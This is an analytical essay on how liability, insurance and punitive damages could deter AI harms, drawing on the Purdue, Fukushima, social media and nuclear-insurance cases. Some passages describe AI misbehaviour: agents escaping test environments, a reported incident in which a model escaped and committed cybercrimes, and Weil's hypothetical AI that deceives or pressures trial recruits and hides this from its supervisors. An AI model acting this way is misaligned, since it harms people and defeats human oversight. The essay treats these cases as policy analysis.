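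After the attack on Hugging Face, a regulator with such a map would have known immediately whom to question. It could have asked the head of security why nobody acted on the earlier warning signs, and the chief safety officer whether anyone had reported them. The boundaries between roles need care, because if an agent escapes during a training run, the heads of research and security might blame each other. The simplest remedy is to make the chief executive responsible for anything the map doesn't clearly assign to someone else.

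Several lawmakers and officials have proposed parts of this approach for AI. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he reintroduced in the House of Lords in 2025, would require businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an "AI responsible officer". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure that the company followed its own safety protocols. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, commits developers to define who oversees, manages and checks the most serious risks, but it does not make those people personally liable.

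A company has little reason to voluntarily draw up an honest map of who is responsible for what. A signed statement putting Sam Altman in charge of releases, for example, would help Adam Raine's parents in their case against him. A map is also not enough without detailed rules. The PRA could fine Abarca because TSB had broken outsourcing rules, and few comparable rules exist for containing or releasing an AI model.

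### Managers' offences in the Online Safety Act

Managers can be imprisoned under the Online Safety Act 2023, but in narrower circumstances. The Act regulates social media, search services and some chatbots, including those that users create for others to talk to. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty.

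A company commits another offence if it disobeys certain Ofcom decisions on protecting children. Its officers are also guilty if they agreed to this or if their neglect caused it. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

In both cases Ofcom has already told the company what it must do, so managers have much clearer warning than John Park had about his warehouses. But the threat of prosecution begins only after a regulator has given an order. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to check the test environment before July 2026, so the threat would not have made anyone there do it. The approach suits incident reporting better, because a manager who personally risked prosecution for a false or incomplete answer would have good reason to check how many times the company had lost control of its agents.

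Enforcing such an offence against Americans would be difficult. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information, but 4chan's lawyers had already said it would not pay. Banking regulators have more leverage over foreigners, because a bank needs their permission to take deposits in Britain and they can refuse to approve its managers. An AI developer needs no such permission to offer a model there.

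## Purdue Pharma: harm spread over many people and many causes

Responsibility for the American opioid epidemic is much harder to assign than responsibility for TSB's computer failure, which everyone knew the bank had caused. Purdue Pharma marketed its painkiller OxyContin deceptively, but doctors chose to prescribe it, some patients misused it, and many of the people who died had moved on to heroin or illegal fentanyl. An affiliate of Purdue pleaded guilty to a federal crime in 2007, and Purdue itself did in 2020. Thousands of people and governments sued, but many victims never made a claim or could not prove what the company had done to them.

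### The guilty pleas of 2007

In May 2007 Purdue Pharma's affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, admitted misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. From late 1995 to mid-2001, some of its staff had promoted the drug as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. They told some doctors that the opioid was harder to extract for injection, although the company's own study showed that an abuser could recover about 68% of it from a crushed tablet.

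Michael Friedman, the former chief executive, Howard Udell, the chief lawyer, and Paul Goldenheim, the former chief scientist, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers, which did not require proof that they knew of the deception. They agreed to pay $34.5 million between them, and the affiliate about $600 million. Each man could have gone to prison for a year. Judge James Jones, in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al* (2007), called the question "a close one" but accepted a deal without prison because prosecutors could not prove that the men knew. The executives received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service, according to testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

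The health department also barred them from federal health programmes, which makes an executive almost unemployable in the drug industry. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judge Upholds HHS OIG Exclusions Imposed Against Responsible Corporate Officers* reports that an administrative judge upheld a 15-year ban in January 2009. The department later reduced the ban to 12 years, and an appeals court held in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) that the department had not justified even that length.

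### Why Purdue offended again

In 2020 Purdue Pharma admitted to a conspiracy that ran from May 2007, the month its affiliate pleaded guilty, until at least March 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, Purdue assured the Drug Enforcement Administration that it was working to keep its opioids off the illegal market while marketing them to more than 100 doctors and other providers it had good reason to suspect of supplying that market. It also paid two doctors to prescribe more of them.

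The three executives convicted in 2007 worked for the Sackler family, whose members owned Purdue and held at least half the seats on its board. The convictions left the people with the most to gain from sales in control. The Justice Department alleged that five family members asked managers in 2012 to win back lost sales, then approved a campaign aimed at doctors who already prescribed extreme quantities. The family settled these civil claims for $225 million, and no court ruled on them.

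The $600 million payment was also small enough for the business to absorb, since Purdue earned about $34 billion in revenue between 1996 and 2019, most of it from OxyContin. Purdue Pharma itself was not convicted in 2007, and it did not answer when Corporate Crime Reporter asked why the affiliate had pleaded guilty instead. The likely reason is that a conviction could have shut OxyContin's maker out of federal health programmes. Purdue Pharma went on selling the drug under a five-year agreement that required independent reviews, but the conspiracy it later admitted covered all five of those years.

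Prison sentences for the executives might have frightened their successors more. Jones's reasoning instead gave the successors some comfort, because ignorance could keep them out of prison even though it would not prevent a conviction. But even a frightened manager would have worked for owners who wanted higher sales and could replace him.

Delay weakened the threat further. The affiliate pleaded guilty six years after the period covered by the charges, and a judge did not sentence Purdue Pharma until April 2026, nearly 19 years after the second conspiracy began. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo told victims, "Your government failed you," according to Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case* (2026).

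The 2007 case may still have deterred Purdue from repeating the false claim that prosecutors had punished, that OxyContin was less addictive. That claim was not part of the company's later plea, which concerned suspicious prescribers, misleading reports to regulators and kickbacks. Purdue may have dropped the claim and found other ways to sell the drug.

By 2020 a larger penalty could have achieved little, because Purdue was already bankrupt. The company agreed to a $3.5 billion fine, a $2 billion forfeiture and a $2.8 billion civil settlement. *DOJ makes $8B settlement with Purdue Pharma, OxyContin manufacturer* (Katersky, Barr and Mallin, 2020) called the total "largely symbolic" because Purdue lacked the assets to pay it.

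### How the owners protected their money

The Sacklers took $10.8 billion out of Purdue between 2008 and 2017, although close to half went to taxes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sacklers to Exit From Complex Purdue Bankruptcy With Billions*. The withdrawals removed about 75% of the company's assets, according to figures in Law360's *Parsing Justices' Toss Of Purdue's Controversial Ch. 11 Plan* (2024). In a brief opposing the family's first settlement, Connecticut argued that the Sacklers began consulting bankruptcy experts in 2007, as they grew aware of their personal liability, and then moved billions overseas.

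That is one side's account. If it is right, the threat of personal liability did change the owners' behaviour, but it led them to protect their money instead of their customers. Polinsky and Shavell treat a defendant's wealth as fixed in their calculations, but the owners of a private company can move theirs out of reach years before the lawsuits. Creditors can sue to recover money that owners moved to escape them, but this adds another slow lawsuit.

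Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The Sacklers did not, but they offered up to $6 billion if the court ended all civil claims against them over opioids, including those of victims who objected. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this arrangement by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that a bankrupt debtor escapes its debts by handing over virtually everything it owns, and that the Sacklers wanted the same protection without doing so. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that a few successful claimants could now take all the money and leave nothing for the others.

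The majority's rule is better for deterrence, although Kavanaugh had a serious point about compensation. Owners have less reason to be careful if they can obtain immunity from every victim's claims by negotiating with only some of the victims.

His fear did not come true. A revised settlement of $7.4 billion took effect on 1 May 2026, and a new company with a public mission replaced Purdue. The Sacklers will contribute about $6.5 billion over 15 years. Victims could accept a smaller payment to keep their right to sue the family, and over 99% of the creditors who voted approved the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*.

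Nearly 90% of the money therefore came from individuals, which supports Kraakman's view that personal liability matters most when the firm cannot pay. Little of it will reach individual victims, who share about $850 million. Newser's *Sackler Family Is Out of the Opioid Business for Good* puts typical payments at around $8,000 or $16,000. Claimants have to prove they were prescribed OxyContin, so someone who became addicted to pills bought on the street gets nothing.

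### Why patients lost in court

Patients had been suing Purdue since the early 2000s, and Jones found that courts had consistently ruled against them on causation. Patients had to show that the company's deception had changed their own doctor's decision. In a Texas case, the doctor testified that he would have prescribed OxyContin even with a better warning. Insurers faced a similar problem. Purdue argued that, for every prescription, they would have to identify the sales representative who had misled the doctor and the cheaper drug the doctor would otherwise have chosen.

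Each of these rulings is defensible, because some patients would have taken OxyContin anyway. Together, they let a company avoid paying for harm it certainly caused to somebody. The same could happen in the chatbot cases if families had only statistics as evidence.

### When each loss is too small to sue over

Diffuse harm can escape liability even when causation is obvious. Suppose an AI system causes a loss of $200 to each of five million people, or $1 billion in total, and a lawsuit costs $20,000. Nobody will sue alone. What the company pays depends on how the law combines the claims:

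| Type of claim | Company pays |
|---|---|
| Individual lawsuits | Nothing |
| A collective claim that 1% of victims join | $10 million |
| A class action for everyone, but only the 5% who file a form are paid | $50 million |
| A class action for everyone, with no money returned to the company | $1 billion |
| A state penalty of $2,500 for each person affected | $12.5 billion |

If 1% join, the company pays one cent for each dollar of harm and would refuse to spend $11 million on a safeguard that prevented all the harm. Polinsky and Shavell's formula would multiply the damages by 100, to $20,000 per claimant. But larger awards attract more claimants, and if 10% joined, the company would pay $10 billion. Including everyone from the start is much simpler. Deterrence does not depend on victims collecting the money, as long as the company does not keep it, so a judge could send unclaimed damages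 to a charity.

### Class actions

In an American class action for damages, a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, except those who opt out. A judge can allow this only if the questions the victims share outweigh their individual ones. Claims over an identical overcharge usually pass this test. In 2005, a New York judge refused to allow a class action over OxyContin because doctors had prescribed the drug, and patients had used it, for different reasons.

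Companies can also prevent class actions by contract. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, the US Supreme Court enforced a clause that made customers bring their claims to arbitration one by one. English courts are stricter about combining claims. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked, because each user would have had to prove damage.

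### Suits by states and public nuisance

A state can sue over the total harm and use statistics to prove it, without showing which sales visit led to which addiction. State attorneys general began investigating Purdue in 2016, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026), and 55 of them signed the final settlement.

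Many of the opioid suits relied on public nuisance, which traditionally covered things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. Courts disagree about extending it to products. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance does not cover the marketing of lawful products. In 2022 a federal judge held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for contributing to San Francisco's opioid crisis by filling suspicious prescriptions. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that a state statute had abolished public nuisance claims over products.

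California, which has sued OpenAI for public nuisance, is one of the states more receptive to such claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous. Plaintiffs who rely on statistics must still prove causation. In 2021, a California judge rejected several local governments' opioid claims because they had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically unnecessary prescriptions.

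### Liability by market share

Sometimes a victim knows which product caused the injury but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a pregnancy drug that could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Many companies made DES to the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell which one had made the mother's pills. The California Supreme Court made each manufacturer liable for a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove it had not made the pills. A company with 10% of sales would pay 10% of each award, so over many cases its payments should roughly match the harm it did.

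New York adopted a version of this rule in 1989, but Illinois rejected it in 1990. Courts also resist applying it to products that differ in how dangerous they are, which is why New York's highest court refused to extend it to handguns in 2001. The rule would not have helped OxyContin patients much, because they knew who had made the drug but could not prove that its marketing had harmed them.

### Penalties per violation

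The total of a per-violation penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation, as in the state suits against OpenAI. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the rate at $1,250 per violation and counted the marketing materials the company had circulated. The appeals court struck out the penalties for sales conversations because the state could not prove what the representatives had said.

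A penalty set this way deters the right amount only if the judge adjusts it to the harm, which raises some of the causation questions the state hoped to avoid.

### The social media verdicts

Two juries reached verdicts against social media companies on consecutive days in 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her depression. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The New Mexico jury imposed the $375 million in penalties on Meta that Florida could use as a model against OpenAI.

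Meta told the Los Angeles jury that Kaley's troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had blamed social media. But her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, even if it was not the only cause or the main one (Hindustan Times, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). The judge also told jurors to ignore what she had watched and consider only the design of the apps, such as endless feeds and autoplay. OxyContin patients had often lost before reaching a jury, so the verdict is an advance for people whose injuries have several causes.

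A case like Kaley's is a poor deterrent by itself. The trial lasted weeks, the jury deliberated for nine days, and Meta had to pay $4.2 million. New Mexico's penalties were nearly 90 times as large. Meta would have to lose about 4,000 cases like Kaley's to match its later $17 billion settlement with state authorities. Her case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth, so its main effect may be to raise the price of settling those claims.

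In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta and Google had both appealed by mid-July. Mark Zuckerberg testified at the trial but was not a defendant, so he will pay none of the damages himself.

### Fraud, biased decisions and dependence on chatbots

Fraud is the hardest of these AI harms to trace, because the victim may not know whose system the criminal used. If the criminal called using a cloned voice, market-share liability could help, provided that several companies sold similar voice-cloning tools without a basic safeguard. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep records, which could prove that their tool was not used for the call. But voice-cloning tools vary in their safeguards, and the developer of a model that anyone can download has no records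 of its use.

Biased decisions suit collective claims better, because the same system assesses everyone. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's software screens out people over 40. A federal judge in California let the age claim proceed as a collective action in May 2025, because older applicants all share the question of whether the software disadvantages them. However, American age discrimination law requires each person to opt in. Someone rejected automatically may never learn that software was involved, so most eligible people may well not join.

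Dependence on chatbots most resembles Kaley's case. Users differ in their histories and in what they lost, so a judge would probably refuse a class action for damages, and individual trials would be slow and expensive. A state would have a better chance if it could compare similar users with and without a particular feature, such as messages that discourage them from ending a conversation. The developer holds most of the data needed for that comparison, and the state would need a court order or a disclosure law to get it.

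## Fukushima: executives sued for a harm no one could pay for

The Sackler family will pay most of the Purdue settlement, but some disasters cost more than any family could pay. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, or $97 billion according to Fortune (2022), over the meltdowns at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The award was probably the largest in any Japanese civil suit, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025), but an appeal court overturned it in 2025. Criminal courts also cleared TEPCO's managers. Both the civil and criminal cases depended on whether the managers could have foreseen a tsunami larger than any that had hit the plant before.

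### The 15.7-metre calculation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami over the plant. Four of its six reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO had built nothing to keep out a higher wave. The water knocked out the power supply, cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

In 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along a stretch of ocean trench that included the sea off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole stretch and 6% for a particular part of it. The following year, it graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

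In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this forecast to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. They presented the figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and told him that keeping the water out might take a wall 10 metres high. Muto decided to have a civil engineering society review the forecast first, which was expected to take about three years. The High Court's judgment in the civil case, published by the Courts of Japan, also describes a meeting of top executives in February 2009. A manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked him why.

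### The criminal case

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone. A citizens' panel twice voted to overrule them, as CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* recounts, so court-appointed lawyers prosecuted Muto, his superior Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata. The charge, professional negligence causing death and injury, covered 44 people who died after the evacuation disrupted their care and 13 people injured in explosions at the plant.

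The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two.

The prosecuting lawyers argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until its defences were ready. They did not claim that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall in time. The courts replied that a duty as drastic as shutting the plant down required evidence that a tsunami above 10 metres was a realistic possibility. They found the 2002 forecast too weak, because it had little support and government agencies had not fully adopted it.

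Maeda (2025), in the legal commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, compares the decision with the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on a train crash that killed 106 people. The railway bosses knew that a train taking a bend much too fast could derail. But the law had not required automatic brakes on bends, most railways had not fitted them there, and the court cleared the bosses. In Japan, a general sense of unease about a danger is not enough for a conviction.

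Justice Kusano agreed with the acquittals but suggested that the prosecuting lawyers might instead have charged the executives with failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government. TEPCO gave its regulator the figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. A duty to report is much easier to justify on uncertain evidence than a duty to shut down, because reporting takes almost no effort or money. It would still have been hard to prove that an earlier report would have saved anyone. In 2002 the regulator had asked TEPCO to calculate the wave that the new forecast implied, but an employee resisted for about 40 minutes and the regulator eventually accepted further research instead.

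### The order to pay 13 trillion yen, and its reversal

The civil case was a derivative suit, like the one against Boeing's directors, so any damages would have gone to TEPCO. The shareholders claimed 22 trillion yen. They had an easier task than shareholders in Delaware because they only had to prove negligence, not bad faith.

In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that five executives had neglected their duties. It ordered four of them to pay 7.1 trillion yen for compensation to victims, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for dealing with the wrecked reactors. It excused the fifth because he took on the responsibility in mid-2010, when any orders he gave would probably have come too late. The law professor Yoichiro Hamabe supports the ruling. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, he argues that TEPCO's managers received the warning and then looked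 for other experts whose opinions would justify delay.

The Tokyo High Court took a more sympathetic view in June 2025, noting that experts had disagreed about the forecast. In a 2004 survey, six earthquake specialists gave an average weight of 60% to the theory that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40% to the theory that they would happen only where they had happened before. TEPCO had also consulted experts and other power companies about Muto's plan, and none of them had opposed it.

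The court also reasoned that if the danger was real enough to require new defences, TEPCO would have had to shut the plant while it built them. The directors therefore needed evidence strong enough to justify an immediate shutdown to the government, local authorities and customers. TEPCO would also have had to close a second plant nearby, and the two together supplied about 23% of its customers' electricity.

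This all-or-nothing approach makes directors harder to hold liable when the possible harm is greatest. The Hand formula gives a more moderate answer. A study that TEPCO had commissioned, but received only after the accident, estimated the chance of a wave above 10 metres at slightly less than 1 in 10,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, the expected harm from a loss of 13.3 trillion yen is about 1.3 billion yen a year. Replacing the electricity from both plants would have cost more than 400 billion yen a year in fuel, far more than the expected harm. But if waterproof doors and seals for the backup power rooms had cost 10 billion yen, they would have paid for themselves in about eight years. If the 2002 forecast of a 6% chance of an earthquake over 30 years is used instead, and every such earthquake is assumed to flood the plant, they would have paid for themselves in less than five months.

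The High Court rejected the argument for waterproofing because, before the accident, engineers would not have relied on it alone against a wave several metres above the site. That may be true, but this reasoning excuses an industry for overlooking a cheap precaution. Judge Learned Hand did not accept a similar excuse from tugboat owners, who pointed out that few tugs carried working radios.

The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that nobody could now be held liable, because earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict, according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*. The High Court had partly addressed this objection by saying that, after Fukushima, courts should expect more of nuclear companies' directors and accept a less specific warning as sufficient. Directors are therefore least likely to pay damages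 for the first disaster of its kind. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Predicted AI disasters

AI developers also face predictions of disasters that have never happened. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly is much higher than any probability TEPCO was given. But it isn't tied to a particular system or way of causing harm. A court that followed the Tokyo High Court would probably not find that the estimate gave Anthropic's directors a duty to stop development.

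A company's own test results are closer to TEPCO's calculation. If a model broke out of its test environment in 3 of 100 trials, the directors would know which system was dangerous and what to fix. They could reasonably ask outside experts to check the result, as Muto did, but they should restrict the model in the meantime. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the accident. A three-year review without temporary protection can easily have the same effect as overlooking the danger.

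Claimants would also have a stronger case if they complained that the company omitted a modest precaution, rather than that it failed to halt all its work. There is some support for this in English law. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a ship had spilled oil into Sydney harbour, where the oil caught fire and damaged other vessels. The Privy Council accepted that the risk of fire was small but still held the ship's operator liable, because a reasonable engineer would have stopped the spill at no cost. By that reasoning, a developer could be negligent for leaving an unnecessary internet connection open during a test, even if experts thought a disaster unlikely.

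### Harm greater than anyone's wealth

Even if the shareholders had won, the four executives could have paid only a tiny part of the 13.3 trillion yen. Shavell analysed the effect of such limits on deterrence in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, so if it risks causing $1 trillion of harm, it behaves as if the harm were $50 billion.

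Suppose the chance of that harm is 1% and a safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $250 million in expected payments, so the company would refuse to spend $300 million on it. Multiplying the damages, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend when defendants often escape liability, would make no difference because the company has no more money to lose.

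Negligence law gives the company slightly more reason to buy safeguards than strict liability does. If the safeguard costs $400 million and a court would treat it as adequate care, the company will buy it, because installing it removes all liability and saves the full $500 million in expected payments. But the company would still refuse to pay $600 million, although society would gain from the safeguard at any price below $5 billion.

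An executive's fortune adds little. Suing a founder with $10 billion invested outside the company would raise the combined saving from $250 million to $300 million. An executive with $20 million would fear losing it, but would lose the same amount whether the harm was $1 billion or $1 trillion, and so has no financial reason to be more careful about the larger danger.

Death also limits personal liability. Katsumata died while the civil appeal was pending, and all but one of his heirs gave up their inheritance. The remaining heir accepted it on terms that limited the heir's liability for Katsumata's debts to the value of the estate.

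Some AI researchers fear a catastrophe that would kill most people or destroy the institutions that enforce the law. No court would be left to hear a claim, so the expected damages are zero, however severe the law is. The threat of prison fails for the same reason. Executives would still fear for their own lives, but that fear wouldn't make them take into account the billions of other people at risk. Only measures that take effect beforehand, such as regulation or a charge for creating the risk, can deter this kind of harm.

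### The nuclear industry's insurance

Nuclear law deals with the judgment-proof problem by arranging in advance who will pay. In Japan and many other countries, the plant's operator alone is liable to victims, whether or not it was at fault, and must carry insurance. Victims therefore do not have to prove whether the operator, the reactor's designer or a parts supplier was to blame. The American Price–Anderson Act of 1957 achieves much the same result by making the operator's insurance cover its suppliers too.

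American operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, payable at roughly $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and shared payments total around $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that amount, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims. The Tokyo District Court awarded damages of about six times that $16 billion.

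The shared layer gives each owner a reason to worry about how its competitors run their plants. But it charges careful and careless owners the same amount, so it does little to reward a company for being safer than the rest.

### Unlimited liability and a state rescue

Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability to victims. But in 2011 it required only 120 billion yen of insurance or equivalent cover for a site like Fukushima Daiichi, less than 1% of the damages the District Court later calculated. TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without public money, according to Hamabe. The government set up a fund to finance TEPCO's compensation payments and took majority control of the company in 2012.

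In January 2026 TEPCO expected compensation to reach 13.67 trillion yen, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). TEPCO's market value was about 1 trillion yen that April. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026) reports that decommissioning costs caused a loss of 454 billion yen in the year to March. TEPCO was still announcing payments from the fund in November.

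The state's payments have been aid rather than damages for its own wrongdoing. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals by evacuees who wanted to hold the state liable alongside TEPCO.

Victims have received far more than a bankrupt company could have paid them. But unlimited liability was already the law when Muto postponed the sea defences, and TEPCO still did not build them. He may have thought the wave too unlikely to matter. But a company that is too important to close can also expect the state to rescue it, which weakens liability as a deterrent. A frontier developer whose systems ran hospitals and government offices might expect the same.

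### Trout's plan for AI

Cristian Trout wants to adapt parts of the nuclear system for AI. In 2024 he proposed that frontier developers alone should be liable for AI catastrophes, up to a limit, even if no one proves they were at fault. Developers would have to insure against these catastrophes. The government would insure the risks that private insurers could not, and charge developers a fee based on the danger.

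Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. The insurer might inspect a developer's tests, refuse to cover a dangerous model, or make the developer bear part of each loss. Trout expects the greatest benefit for rare disasters that hurt people who are not the company's customers, because customers can stop buying an unsafe product. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes, which is similar to what happened at Hugging Face the following year.

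Suppose the law makes the same $50 billion company buy $200 billion of insurance. At a 1% chance of disaster, a fair premium is $2 billion. The safeguard that halves the risk now saves the company $1 billion in premiums, four times what it saved without insurance. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is effective and lowers the premium when it is. The cover also has to exceed what the company could lose anyway, so a requirement of $16 billion, the size of the American nuclear pool, would not make this company any more careful.

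Trout recommends requiring insurance for catastrophes but not for routine claims. He would like the few largest developers to share a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The members would share an interest in safety research and in stopping one reckless company from damaging the whole industry. He would forbid a developer to use a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else, because no outsider would check the developer's risks.

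Under the plan, a mutual of five developers might struggle to raise $200 billion after a disaster that frightened investors away from all five. Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and premiums set too low would encourage developers to take risks. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win customers, and have sometimes encouraged those customers to comply only superficially or hide information. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer with an interest in the subject, but states that it did not fund the research.

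Exclusive liability might also protect the people who run AI companies. The Tokyo High Court held that the nuclear compensation law made TEPCO responsible for Fukushima, and it refused to relax the usual requirement to prove that directors were negligent. An AI statute that copied the nuclear rule should specify whether a company, its shareholders or a regulator could still pursue a careless executive.

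### What insurers will cover

Private insurers are far from offering what Trout proposes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Some specialist insurers cover AI errors, mainly for businesses that use AI or build products with it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster.

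Insurers can cope with one large claim more easily than with thousands at once, and a flaw in a widely used model could harm all its users on the same day. Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of the insurance industry suggests that insurers have not solved this problem. Developers also have little reason to seek more cover, because a company gains nothing by insuring against damages it could never pay. Trout therefore thinks the insurance has to be compulsory.

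### Is a cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price–Anderson Act argue that its limit on liability is a subsidy. Kierans and colleagues point out that the harm above the cap remains, so victims or taxpayers have to bear it. For the company worth $50 billion, a $16 billion cap would reduce expected payments from $500 million to $160 million. The company would have less reason to buy safeguards and more reason to expand a dangerous business.

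Defenders reply that victims could never collect more than a company's assets, so the cap takes nothing from them, and in return they receive prompt payment from a fund without having to prove fault. Insurers also need to know the most they might have to pay. The argument about assets is good for a reactor owned by a subsidiary with few other assets, but much weaker for a technology company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which could pay far more than $16 billion. A cap for AI developers would avoid this part of the subsidy only if it were at least as high as the value of the largest company it protected.

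## Punitive damages for near misses: a proposal for AI

Damages after a disaster do little to deter a company that could pay only a small part of them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore proposes that AI developers pay punitive damages when a small harm reveals that their system could have caused a catastrophe. He would combine these with strict liability for the harm that advanced AI systems actually cause.

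### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

Weil thinks judges ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a developer that runs all the standard safety checks before releasing a model. A criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model for an enormous internet scam. Weil expects the developer to owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

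That probably overstates the developer's protection, because knowing that a safeguard will fail is good evidence of carelessness. But he is right about models that nobody knows how to make safe, since the victim cannot name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take.

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. According to Weil's summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite is liable for injuries from the debris, and the owner of a pet tiger is liable for its bites. Weil wants judges to extend this rule to training and releasing AI systems whose abilities are unpredictable and whose goals their makers cannot control.

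The test leaves room for argument. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a judge could decide that training is uncommon but use is not. Fraud causes financial rather than physical harm, so its victims might still have to prove negligence. Judges could also reject a claim because the developer could not have foreseen exactly how its system would go wrong. Weil asks them to require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

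### The price of a near miss

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining and does not tell its supervisors. Some participants fall seriously ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but the developer could not have been sure that the system's dishonesty would be limited to a drug trial. A more capable system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

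Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm, and that the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $50 million of it. If the release also carries a 10% chance of a near miss, punitive damages would have to be $9.5 billion per near miss to cover the remaining $950 million. After a near miss, a founder with 10% of the shares would lose about $950 million, although the company would be the defendant.

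In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for dividing this sum among victims:

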